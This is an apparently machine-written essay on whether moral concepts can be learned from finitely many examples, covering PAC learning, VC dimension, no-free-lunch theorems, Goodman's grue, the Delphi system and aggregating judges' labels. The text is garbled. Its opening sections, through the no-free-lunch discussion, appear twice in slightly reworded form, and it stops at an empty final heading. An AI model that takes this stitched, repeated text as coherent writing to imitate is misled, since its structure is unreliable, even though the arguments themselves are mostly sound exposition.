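# Can moral concepts be learned from a finite number of examples?

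## What would it mean to learn a normative concept from examples?

Learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies how a learner can get from particular instances to a general rule, and how many instances that takes. Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold began one line of it in the 1960s, and Leslie Valiant began another in 1984. Moral words are an obvious subject for the theory because people learn much of their use from examples. A parent calls one act unkind and lets another pass. A company that trains a chatbot marks some answers acceptable and others not. Everyone sees only a finite number of such examples, yet goes on to judge cases that no teacher mentioned. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) applies the theory to AI training, with a framework for working out when a learner that has met a limited set of requirements will also meet the rest.

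### Cases, concepts and learners

A *case* is one described act or situation. A *normative concept* is a concept about what people ought to do or value, such as wrong, permitted, fair or cruel. Learning theorists treat a concept as just a set of cases, so the concept *wrong* is the set of all wrong cases. Two people have the same concept if they would sort every possible case alike, even if their reasons differ. This definition leaves out those reasons. A Kantian and a utilitarian often agree on a verdict but disagree about why, so *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) collects both a verdict and the moral consideration behind it from its human annotators and language models. Still, treating concepts as sets is convenient because sets can be counted.

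A *labelled example* is a case together with a verdict on whether the concept applies to it. The example is positive if the concept applies and negative if it does not, so the positive examples of *wrong* are wrong acts. The *concept class* is the set of candidate concepts, which Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, calls "the set of possibilities the learner is willing to entertain". A *learner* is any rule that takes a finite list of labelled examples and returns a concept. Children and neural networks count as learners, and so does a rule that sees ten acts labelled wrong and concludes that the next one is not wrong.

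*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real learner, Delphi, an AI system trained on 1.7 million moral verdicts from crowdworkers. Delphi labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. A few words of context can therefore change its verdict on the same kind of act. A learner whose concept class contained only absolute bans on kinds of act could not reproduce those three labels.

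### Exactly, approximately or eventually right

Success can mean three things here. The most demanding is for the learner to be *exactly right* after finitely many examples, and to know it. This happens when the examples rule out every candidate in the class except one. It is possible for some concepts and not others, and it always depends on the class, because the learner could no longer be certain if the class included another candidate that fit the examples.

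A learner is *approximately right* if its concept errs only rarely. Aaronson sets out the standard version, "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning. The learner sees labelled cases drawn at random from some source and is then tested on further random cases from the same source. It fixes in advance the error rate ε and the failure probability δ that it will tolerate. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it must have at least a 99% chance of ending up with a concept that misjudges no more than one case in twenty. As Aaronson points out, no finite sample is enough if either tolerance is zero, because a sufficiently rare case may never appear in it. This standard is awkward for ethics because it weighs errors by how often they occur, so a learner can meet it and still misjudge some rare and terrible kind of case every time.

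A learner is *eventually right* if it arrives at the correct concept after a finite number of examples and never changes its guess again. This is called identification in the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates it with an ornithologist who wonders whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist says yes after the first black raven and retracts only if a raven of another colour appears. A sceptical one says nothing until the evidence is conclusive. If all ravens are black, the sceptic never answers the question, while the bold one is right from the first bird onwards. But "no bell tolls", in William James's phrase, to signal that the bold one has reached the right answer.

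Neither approximate nor eventual success guarantees the other. A learner might always keep its error rate below 5% but never stop switching between slightly different concepts. Another might eventually reach exactly the right concept, but only after a period of bad guesses whose length nobody can bound in advance.

### Judges' verdicts and moral truth

All of these standards compare the learner's concept with a target. For a moral word, the target could be how certain judges apply the word or what is in fact wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on Delphi, illustrates the difference with the sentences "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's builders wanted it to learn only the first kind of knowledge, and they published their collection of verdicts without vouching for its correctness. Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on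 92.8% of the verdicts it had not seen in training. This figure measures how well it predicted those judges, most of whom were educated, white and living in the United States.

Critics doubted that a machine that prints "it's wrong" could be purely descriptive. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a moral judgement is by nature a prescription, so a system built to judge is normative whatever its builders intend. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) emphasizes the gap between predicting moral judgements and deciding how to act. Even if a model predicts perfectly that 70% of annotators will call an act right and 30% will call it wrong, it doesn't yet follow that a machine should act in any particular way.

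LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and doubt that the second target, moral truth, exists. Moral realists hold that moral claims report facts. Non-cognitivists hold that such claims are neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that they are all false. If the realists are mistaken, there is no ground truth to score a learner against, and LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. This is a good argument against inferring moral truth from survey data. It does not rule out the more modest target, because the theory needs only some fixed sorting of the cases, which a consistent judge provides under any of these views.

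A learner can reproduce people's moral judgments perfectly and still not learn which acts are right. In one of the trolley problems that LaCroix and Luccioni discuss, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push. According to some forms of utilitarianism, the bystander should do both. If they are correct, a learner that matches the popular verdicts without error has learned the wrong concept.

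"The judges" do not always supply a single target, either. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that a model predicts individual moral labels better when it has a component for each annotator's leanings. The disagreement is therefore partly systematic, and to that extent different annotators are teaching different concepts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* uses the majority label among three annotators as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth".

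John Rawls, whose work Delphi's builders cite as their model, proposed in 1951 to look for the pattern in many people's judgements about many cases. He later let general principles overrule judgements that did not fit them, as part of a process of mutual adjustment he called reflective equilibrium. This is one way to move from verdicts towards something with a better claim to be correct, but it allows the labels themselves to change, whereas the basic kind of learner takes its labels as given. Most of the evidence on AI systems concerns verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that researchers mainly check whether models match human judgements.

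### Why examples alone settle nothing

Suppose that only three yes-or-no features matter to whether an act is wrong: whether it breaks a promise, whether it harms someone, and whether the person affected agreed to it. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. A concept of wrongness classifies each case as wrong or not wrong, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) do the same count in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, where a learner must classify bowls of oatmeal as tasty or not tasty, and each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not.

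A teacher now labels five of the eight cases. If the person affected has not agreed, breaking a promise is wrong, harming someone is wrong, doing both is wrong, and doing neither is fine. Doing neither is also fine if the person has agreed. Each label halves the number of candidate concepts, so five labels reduce it from 256 to 8. The person has agreed in all three unlabeled cases, which the eight remaining concepts classify as follows.

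| What agreement excuses | Broken promise only | Harm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Everything | fine | fine | fine |
| A broken promise, but never harm | fine | wrong | wrong |
| Harm, but never a broken promise | wrong | fine | wrong |
| Either one alone, but not both together | fine | fine | wrong |
| Only both together | wrong | wrong | fine |
| Any act that breaks a promise | fine | wrong | fine |
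| Any act that does harm | wrong | fine | fine |

Each column has four "wrong" and four "fine", so a majority vote among the eight surviving concepts ties on every open case. A learner that began by holding all 256 concepts equally plausible still gives each open case a probability of one half of being "wrong". Two more labels would leave two concepts, which disagree on the last case. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form. With n cases, k possible labels and m cases already labelled, k to the power n − m concepts fit the examples, and they divide equally among the k labels for any unlabelled case.

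This is the simplest of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer made famous in the 1990s. Wolpert concluded from them that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion, and I think they are right to if the average is its only support. Anyone who weights all 256 concepts equally is already assuming that labelled cases carry no information about unlabelled ones, and nobody has given a reason to assume that.

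## What would it mean to learn a normative concept from examples?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how a learner can infer a general rule from particular instances, and how many instances that takes. Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold began one line of it in the 1960s, and Leslie Valiant began another in 1984. Moral words are an obvious subject for the theory, because people learn much of their use from examples. A parent calls one act unkind and lets another pass, and a company training a chatbot marks some answers acceptable and others not. Learners see only a finite number of such examples, yet they go on to judge cases that no teacher mentioned. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) applies the theory to AI training and gives a framework for determining when a learner that satisfies a limited set of requirements will also satisfy the rest.

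### Cases, concepts and learners

A *case* is one described act or situation. A *normative concept* is a concept about what people ought to do or value, such as wrong, permitted, fair or cruel. Learning theorists treat a concept as just a set of cases, so the concept *wrong* is the set of all wrong cases. Two people then have the same concept if they would sort every possible case alike, even if their reasons differ. This definition is thin because it leaves out reasons. A Kantian and a utilitarian often agree on a verdict but disagree about why, so *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) collects both a verdict and the moral consideration behind it from its human annotators and language models. The thin definition is still very convenient, because we can count sets.

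A *labelled example* is a case together with a verdict on whether the concept applies to it. The example is positive if the concept applies and negative if it does not, so wrong acts are the positive examples of *wrong*. A *learner* is any rule that takes a finite list of labelled examples and returns a concept. This definition covers children and neural networks, but also bad rules, such as one that classifies the next act as fine after ten acts have been labelled wrong. The *concept class* contains all the candidate concepts, or "the set of possibilities the learner is willing to entertain" (Aaronson 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*).

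*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real learner, Delphi, an AI system trained on 1.7 million moral verdicts from crowdworkers. Delphi labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. A learner whose concept class contained only absolute bans on kinds of act could not reproduce all three labels, because the verdict changes with the reason for killing the bear.

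### Exactly, approximately or eventually right

Learning a concept from examples can mean three things. In the most demanding sense, the learner identifies the concept *exactly* after finitely many examples and knows that it has done so. This happens when the examples rule out all but one member of the class of candidate concepts. The learner's certainty always depends on that class, because adding another candidate that fits the examples would remove it.

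A learner is *approximately right* if its concept errs only rarely. Aaronson sets out the standard version, "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning. The learner sees a labelled sample of cases drawn at random from some source, and is tested on cases drawn the same way. It fixes in advance the error rate ε and the failure probability δ it will tolerate. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it must have at least a 99% chance of ending up with a concept that misjudges no more than one case in twenty. Aaronson points out that no finite sample is enough if either tolerance is zero, because a sufficiently rare case may never turn up. The standard is awkward for ethics because it weighs errors by how often they occur, so a learner can meet it and still misjudge every case of some rare and terrible kind.

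A learner is *eventually right* if it arrives at the correct concept after some finite number of examples and never changes its guess again. This is called identification in the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates the idea with an ornithologist who wonders whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist says yes after the first black raven and retracts only if a raven of another colour appears. A sceptical one says nothing until the evidence is conclusive. If all ravens are in fact black, the sceptic never answers the question, while the bold one has been right since the first bird. However, in William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" to signal that the bold one's answer is right.

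Neither approximate nor eventual success guarantees the other. A learner might keep its error rate below 5% but never stop switching between slightly different concepts. Another might eventually reach exactly the right concept, but nobody can set a limit in advance on how long it will guess badly first.

### Judges' verdicts and moral truth

All of these standards compare the learner's concept with a target. For a moral word such as "wrong", the target could be how certain judges apply the word or what is in fact wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on Delphi, illustrates the difference with the sentences "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's builders wanted facts of the first kind, and they published their collection of verdicts without vouching for its correctness. On verdicts it had not seen in training, Delphi agreed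 with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. That figure measures how well Delphi predicts those judges, most of whom were educated, white and living in the United States.

Critics doubted that a machine which prints "it's wrong" could be purely descriptive. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a moral judgement is by nature a prescription, so a system built to judge is normative whatever its builders intend. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) questions the step from predicting people's judgements to deciding how to act. Even if a model predicted perfectly that 70% of annotators would call an act right and 30% would call it wrong, it is far from obvious what would follow about how a machine should act.

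LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, point out that there may be no moral truth to learn. Moral realists hold that moral claims report facts. Non-cognitivists hold that they are neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that they are all false. If realism is wrong, there is no ground truth to score a learner against, and nobody is entitled to assume realism. This is a good argument against inferring moral truth from survey data. It does not count against the more modest target, because the theory needs only a fixed sorting of the cases, which a consistent judge provides under any of these views.

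A learner can match people's moral judgments perfectly and still not learn which acts are right. In one of the trolley problems that LaCroix and Luccioni discuss, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge. Most people say they would divert the trolley but would not push the person. Some forms of utilitarianism recommend both diverting and pushing. If those forms are correct, a learner that fits the popular verdicts without error has learned the wrong concept.

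"The judges" also do not always supply a single target. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that a model with a component for each annotator's leanings predicts individual moral labels better than a model without one. So the disagreement is partly systematic, and to that extent the annotators are teaching different concepts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* uses the majority label among three annotators as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth".

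John Rawls, whose work Delphi's builders took as their model, proposed in 1951 to look for the pattern in many people's judgements about many cases. He later proposed adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other, so that a general principle could overrule a judgement that conflicted with it. This process, known as reflective equilibrium, is one way to get from verdicts to conclusions with a better claim to be correct, but it can change the labels, which a learner of the basic kind takes as given. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing evaluations rely mainly on verdicts, checking whether models match human judgements.

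### Why examples alone settle nothing

Suppose that only three yes-or-no features matter to whether an act is wrong: whether it breaks a promise, whether it harms someone, and whether the person affected agreed to it. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. A concept of wrongness classifies each case as wrong or not wrong, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, do the same count for a learner who must sort bowls of oatmeal into tasty and not tasty, where each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not.

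Suppose a teacher labels five of the eight cases. When the person affected has not agreed, the teacher labels breaking a promise, harming someone, and doing both as wrong, and doing neither as fine. The teacher also labels doing neither with agreement as fine. Each label halves the number of candidate concepts, from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. The three unlabeled cases all involve someone who agreed, and the eight remaining concepts classify them as follows.

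| What agreement excuses | Broken promise only | Harm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Everything | fine | fine | fine |
| A broken promise, but never harm | fine | wrong | wrong |
| Harm, but never a broken promise | wrong | fine | wrong |
| Either one alone, but not both together | fine | fine | wrong |
| Only both together | wrong | wrong | fine |
| Any act that breaks a promise | fine | wrong | fine |
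| Any act that does harm | wrong | fine | fine |

Each column has four "wrong" and four "fine", so a majority vote among the remaining concepts ties on every open case. A learner that began by holding all 256 concepts equally plausible now gives "wrong" a probability of one half on each open case, as it did before seeing any examples. Two more labels would leave two concepts, which would still disagree on the last case. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form. If m of n cases have been labelled and there are k possible labels, then k^(n − m) concepts fit the examples, and they divide equally among the k labels on any unlabelled case.

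This is a simple version of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Wolpert concluded from them that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because giving all possible concepts equal weight already assumes that labelled cases carry no information about unlabelled ones, and Wolpert gave no good reason for that assumption. Their objection does not affect a weaker claim, that for any rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. So every such learner needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some concepts over others that does not come from the examples. How well the learner performs then depends on how closely this bias matches the targets that actually occur, a relationship that *What is important about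 the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses in a formula.

A learner can favour some concepts over others by restricting its candidates or by ranking them. If the learner in the table considers only the top two rows, where agreement excuses nothing in one and everything in the other, then a label on any one of the three open cases settles the other two. Or it can keep all 256 concepts and start with a *prior*, a judgement of how plausible each one is before it sees any examples.

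A small class of functions is not necessarily a good one. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 whose values at 4, 8 and 11 are 4, 8 and 11. The intuitive guess is that the function returns its input, so its value at 0 is 0. A cubic polynomial (in arithmetic modulo 19) fits the three points equally well, but its value at 0 is 9. The intuitive guess belongs to one class of 361 functions and the cubic belongs to another class of the same size, so size gives no reason to prefer either.

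Experience alone cannot show which leanings work, because finding that out is another learning problem and the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born to compute one fixed function. Each day brings one new input, and a wrong answer is fatal. After three days, every survivor handles the three tested inputs correctly. But if the original population contained all functions in equal shares, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. To do better, the population must have favored some functions from the start.

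### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s without a counting argument. He defined a thing as *grue* if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that any emerald first examined after t will be blue.

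The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why *grue* can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, as most people are inclined to do. Someone who grew up with *grue* and *bleen* (blue before t and green after) would have to define *green* as grue before t and bleen after, so their definition of *green* would mention a date too. Goodman favored *green* because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have made far more predictions with it. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to learn how certain judges apply a word, since a learner who shares their habits will tend to extend the word as they do. But it offers little help to someone who wants moral truth, because bigoted categories can become entrenched too.

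Learning theorists have a different reply. Suppose the only candidates are "all green" and "all grue", with one version of *grue* for each possible time t. A learner who guesses "all green" until a blue emerald turns up will settle on the truth whichever candidate is correct. A learner who always expects the switch to blue to come next will never settle on "all green", even if it is true. This argument for *green* works in any vocabulary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it depends on which candidates are on the list, and that the same reasoning favours *grue* with some other lists.

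### A promise with an unknown threshold

A small moral example has the same structure. Every case is a broken promise, and the cases differ only in how much harm the breach averts, measured in whole numbers from 0 upwards. Missing a promised dinner to drive a neighbour to the clinic is low on the scale, and breaking a promise to save a life is much higher. In one family of candidates, breaking a promise is wrong unless it averts harm of at least size n, where n is a whole number from 1 upwards. The set of wrong cases is then 0 to n − 1. The rival candidate is that breaking a promise is always wrong, so its set contains every number. The learner does not know whether there is such an n or, if there is, what it is.

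Suppose a teacher marks breaches that avert harm of 3, 10 and 40 as wrong. These examples rule out every threshold up to 40. They still fit 41 and every higher threshold, and they also fit "always wrong", which relates to those thresholds as *green* relates to the many versions of *grue*. If the teacher then marks a breach that averts harm of 60 as permitted, that rules out "always wrong" and every threshold above 60, leaving the twenty from 41 to 60.

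The example puts all harms on one scale and ignores who made the promise and to whom. It also assumes that if averting a certain amount of harm excuses breaking the promise, averting any larger amount does too. Without that assumption, a concept that permits breaking the promise at 60 and forbids it at 61 would also fit the teacher's labels.

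## How many labelled cases does a learner need?

The table of eight concepts showed that a learner with no leanings can't use labels to decide unlabelled cases. If the learner considers only some of the possible concepts, the same kind of counting shows how many labels are enough for it to be approximately right. The standard is again PAC learning, which Valiant introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). A concept class is PAC learnable if, for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number m such that a learner given m random labelled cases has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same learner and the same m must work for every target concept in the class and every distribution the cases are drawn from.

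### Rules that survive by luck

For a finite class, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive m in a few lines. Call a candidate bad if it misjudges more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad candidate agrees with the label on one random case with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m labels with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H has |H| candidates, there are at most |H| bad ones, and the chance that any of them fits all the labels is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

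m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many cases, the learner can pick any candidate that fits the labels.

Suppose a learner describes acts by 20 yes-or-no features and assumes that the moral rule is a conjunction, meaning that an act is permitted exactly when it meets every condition on some list, such as breaking no promise and harming nobody. The rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ candidates, about 3.5 billion. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives (21.97 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 500 labelled cases. The chance that a given bad rule fits all 500 labels by luck is at most about seven in a trillion, so the chance that any of the 3.5 billion candidates is a bad rule that fits them all is at most about 2.5%.

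Now suppose the learner considers every possible way of sorting the cases. With 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, there are 2^1,048,576 candidates, and the formula gives about 14.5 million labelled cases, almost fourteen times as many as exist. This overestimates the number needed, but a learner with no preference among the candidates can still only memorise, and it gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average. To bring its error down to 5%, it must see 90% of all cases. If every case is equally likely, this takes about 2.4 million random draws, because many draws repeat a case.

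The restriction to conjunctions can also settle cases that no teacher has labelled. If the permitted acts in the eight-case example must form a conjunction, only the first row of the table, in which agreement excuses nothing, fits the teacher's five labels. The learner can then judge the harming of someone who agreed to it, even though it was never shown such a case.

The number of cases depends very unevenly on what the learner asks for.

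| Candidates | Error rate ε | Failure probability δ | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions over 20 features | 0.05 | 0.05 | 500 |
| Conjunctions over 20 features | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 716 |
| Conjunctions over 20 features | 0.001 | 0.05 | 24,968 |
| All rules over 20 features | 0.05 | 0.05 | 14.5 million |

Raising the confidence or adding candidate rules requires few extra examples, because both enter the formula through a logarithm. Aaronson connects this with Occam's razor. The logarithm of the size of a class is roughly the number of bits needed to write down one of its members, so a class of short rules needs few examples. Greater accuracy requires many more examples, which is a problem for ethics. Suppose that one case in 10,000 involves some atrocity. A sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no such case. To guarantee that the learner gets at least some of these cases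 right, we need ε below 0.0001, and the formula then gives about 250,000 labelled cases.

### Infinitely many candidates

The formula gives no finite answer for the promise with an unknown threshold, because that class is infinite. The problem is still easy, because most candidates in the class differ only on cases that the learner will rarely or never meet. It is therefore more useful to count the ways the class can label a given set of cases than to count its candidates. A class *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some candidate in the class produces those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If it shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

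A broken promise that averts harm of 10 is permitted if the threshold is 5 and wrong if it is 20, so the class shatters this single case. If a second broken promise averts harm of 40, no threshold makes the first permitted and the second wrong. No other pair can be labelled in all four ways either, so the VC dimension is 1. Aaronson's example of a class with dimension 2 is the set of all intervals on a line. If a gift counts as generous when its size lies between a minimum and a maximum, varying the two limits can produce all four labellings of two gifts of different sizes, but no choice of limits makes a small gift and a large gift generous while excluding one in between.

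Without the assumption that averting more harm never makes an excuse worse, the wrong breaches could correspond to any set of harm sizes. The class would then shatter every finite set of cases, so its VC dimension would be infinite.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Finite dimension is necessary because of the same tie as in the table of eight concepts. Suppose a class shatters a set of 2m cases, and the source draws only from that set, with equal probability. After m labels, at least half of the cases are still unseen, and the class contains every possible labelling of them, so the learner can do no better than guess on those cases. If the dimension is infinite, this construction works for every m. If the dimension is a finite number d, a learner still needs at least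 (d − 1)/(32ε) labelled cases for some target and some source (Skalse, 2023, *VC Theory Overview*).

In the promise example, 59 labelled cases are enough to give the learner at least a 95% chance of an error rate of 5% or less. Suppose the learner judges a breach wrong if the harm it averts is no greater than the largest averted harm in any case the teacher has marked wrong, and permitted otherwise. Its only mistakes are then to permit some wrong breaches just below the true threshold. Its error rate exceeds 5% only if all m labelled cases miss a band of wrong breaches that makes up more than 5% of the source. The chance of that is below 0.95^m, which falls under 5% at m = 59.

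This learner can err only by permitting a wrong breach. A more cautious learner could permit a breach only if it averts at least as much harm as some breach the teacher has marked permitted. It would err only by forbidding permissible breaches, and it would also need 59 cases.

In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018) applied the finite-class formula to a machine that learns which action to take in each moral context. They concluded that such a machine can be proven to act morally, within a margin of error, if the correct policy belongs to a known class and training cases are unlimited. They concede that meeting these conditions may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand. If a model has d adjustable numbers with k possible settings each, |H| = k^d, and the required number of cases grows in proportion to d. A network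 with a million such numbers, each stored in 16 bits, would need about 222 million labelled cases.

Delphi is a far larger network and had less than a hundredth as many labelled cases, yet it predicted most new verdicts correctly. Skalse explains why networks generally do much better than the bounds suggest. The bounds have to cover every target that a network could represent, including the hardest to learn, and most of those targets never come up in practice. A bound in the hundreds of millions is therefore no evidence that a moral concept is hard to learn.

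### Judges who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that every label is correct and that the target is among the candidates. Both assumptions can fail with human judges, who get tired, change their minds, and may respond to something that the 20 features leave out. *Agnostic* learning drops both assumptions. It measures error as disagreement with the judges' labels, and the learner only has to come within ε of the lowest error in the class. If the best rule disagrees with 12% of the labels, a learner with ε = 0.05 may return one that disagrees with as many as 17%.

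The obvious method is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels in the sample. This works if the sample gives a fair picture of every candidate. Simovici, in *Learning via Uniform Convergence*, calls a sample ε-representative if each candidate's error on the sample is within ε of its true error. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a larger gap at no more than 2e^(−2mε²). Adding up over all the candidates, as before, gives

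m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

For conjunctions over 20 features, with ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 5,100 labelled cases, ten times as many as with perfect judges. The chosen rule could still appear five percentage points more accurate than it is, and the best rule five points less accurate, so the learner could choose a rule ten points less accurate than the best. To come within five points with the same confidence, it needs about 20,500 cases, because the tolerance is squared in the formula and halving it quadruples the number. The condition for learnability stays the same, however. Skalse notes that a class is agnostically learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

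Checking a rule that has already been learned takes far fewer labelled cases than learning one. With one candidate rule instead of 3.5 billion, the formula gives 738 fresh cases, whether the rule is a short list of conditions or a huge neural network. A test on unseen verdicts can therefore be trustworthy for a system like Delphi even when no bound would have predicted its success, so long as later cases come from the same source as the test.

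A learner can still find the correct rule when some labels are randomly wrong, but it needs more labels. Suppose a judge mislabels a random fifth of the cases. The correct rule then disagrees with 20% of the labels, while a rule that misjudges 5% of cases disagrees with 23%, so the learner can tell them apart given enough labels. With perfect labels, each new case multiplies the chance that a bad rule still fits every label by at most 0.95. With this much noise, the Chernoff bound gives a factor of 0.99 for the chance that a bad rule fits the labels at least as well as the correct one. About 2,500 labelled cases are then enough for the 20-feature class, five times as many as without noise.

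More labels do not correct systematic mistakes when judges get a kind of case wrong more often than right. Suppose that one case in ten is a lie told to spare someone's feelings, that such lies are in fact wrong, and that judges call them fine 70% of the time. If all the other labels are correct, the correct rule disagrees with 7% of the labels. A rule that permits these lies disagrees with only 3%, so the learner will choose it if it is in the class, and more labels will make that choice more certain. If the judges had called these lies fine 30% of the time, the two figures would be reversed and the learner would find the correct rule. The learner cannot tell from the labels alone whether most judgments of these lies are correct.

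### Several judges

In *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, Zhang and Conitzer (2019) work out when asking more people solves this problem. They have in mind the designers of a self-driving car or a kidney exchange, who must decide how many people to question and how many questions to ask each. In their model there is one correct concept. Each judge has a personal concept, which is a random distortion of the correct one, and applies it without mistakes. The learner knows which judge gave each label and tries to recover the correct concept exactly. Zhang and Conitzer leave open whether moral questions have a correct concept, and suggest that anyone who doubts this can treat the concept as "merely a useful fiction".

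They analyse two general methods. One pools all the labels and picks the concept that disagrees with the fewest. It works if the judges' concepts are on average closer to the correct concept than to any other, by some gap α. The number of labels needed then grows in proportion to ln(|H|/δ)/α². With enough judges, one label from each is sufficient. The other learns each judge's concept separately and decides every case by a majority vote among these concepts. It works if, on every possible case, a judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

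The method of combining judges' labels can affect which rule a learner selects. In a small example with three judges and nine labels, pooling the labels selects a single rule. Taking the majority label on each case first, then finding the rule that best fits those majority labels, leaves four rules tied.

Zhang and Conitzer get sharper results when each of n considerations counts either for or against an act and the balance decides the verdict. Each judge counts each consideration in the correct direction, except that with probability η a coin toss decides the direction instead. A simple method that checks how the verdicts vary with each consideration then needs a number of labels roughly proportional to n ln n, compared with about n² for their general guarantee for pooling. They also prove that the number of judges must grow at least in proportion to ln(n/δ)/(1 − η)², even if the learner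 knows every judge's concept completely, so asking the same few people more questions cannot replace asking more people.

With 20 considerations and η = 0.2, for example, a judge gets each consideration backwards with probability 0.1. The chance that one judge gets all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and a learner who copies that judge perfectly has the same chance. If nine judges vote on each consideration, the majority has about a 98% chance of getting all 20 right.

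This improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes. In a society where most people accept slavery, a randomly chosen judge is probably wrong about it, and neither method recovers the truth. Zhang and Conitzer give an extreme case in which every judge has the same distorted concept, which is closer to some other concept than to the correct one. The voting method needs a majority, so it also fails on questions that split a society into two equal camps. Treating the correct concept as a useful fiction does not avoid these problems. It is useful only where the judges' views cluster around a single centre, and even then the method finds that centre whether or not it is morally right.

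### Enough examples but too much computing

A learner may have enough labelled cases and still be unable to find a rule that fits them. The search is easy if the rule is a conjunction. The learner starts with all 40 possible conditions, two for each feature (present or absent), and strikes out every condition that some permitted case fails to meet. The remaining conditions form a rule that fits all the labels, and 500 cases require at most 20,000 checks.

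A rule could instead have three lists of conditions and permit any act that meets every condition on at least one list. An act might be permitted because it harms nobody, because the person harmed has agreed, or because it is a proportionate act of self-defence. There are at most 3⁶⁰ such rules, so about 1,400 labelled cases are enough. Finding three lists that fit those cases is much harder. Zhang and Conitzer cite a standard result that no efficient algorithm can learn this class of rules unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve with the help of random choices, which few complexity theorists believe.

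The result applies to learners that must state their answer as three lists. A learner can avoid the difficult search by using one long list of conditions that each offer three alternatives, such as "harms nobody, or has consent, or is self-defence". Every rule with three lists translates into this form, and the striking-out method works on it. But there are 9,120 possible conditions of this kind, so the bound rises to about 126,000 labelled cases, roughly ninety times as many as with three lists.

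If the basic assumptions of cryptography hold, some classes of functions cannot feasibly be learned, even though the functions are easy to compute and the classes are small enough to need few examples. Aaronson describes pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute for anyone who knows a secret key but look random to every efficient observer without it. An efficient learner that could predict such a function from examples could also tell it apart from a random one, which by assumption no efficient method can do.

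### Are human values unlearnable?

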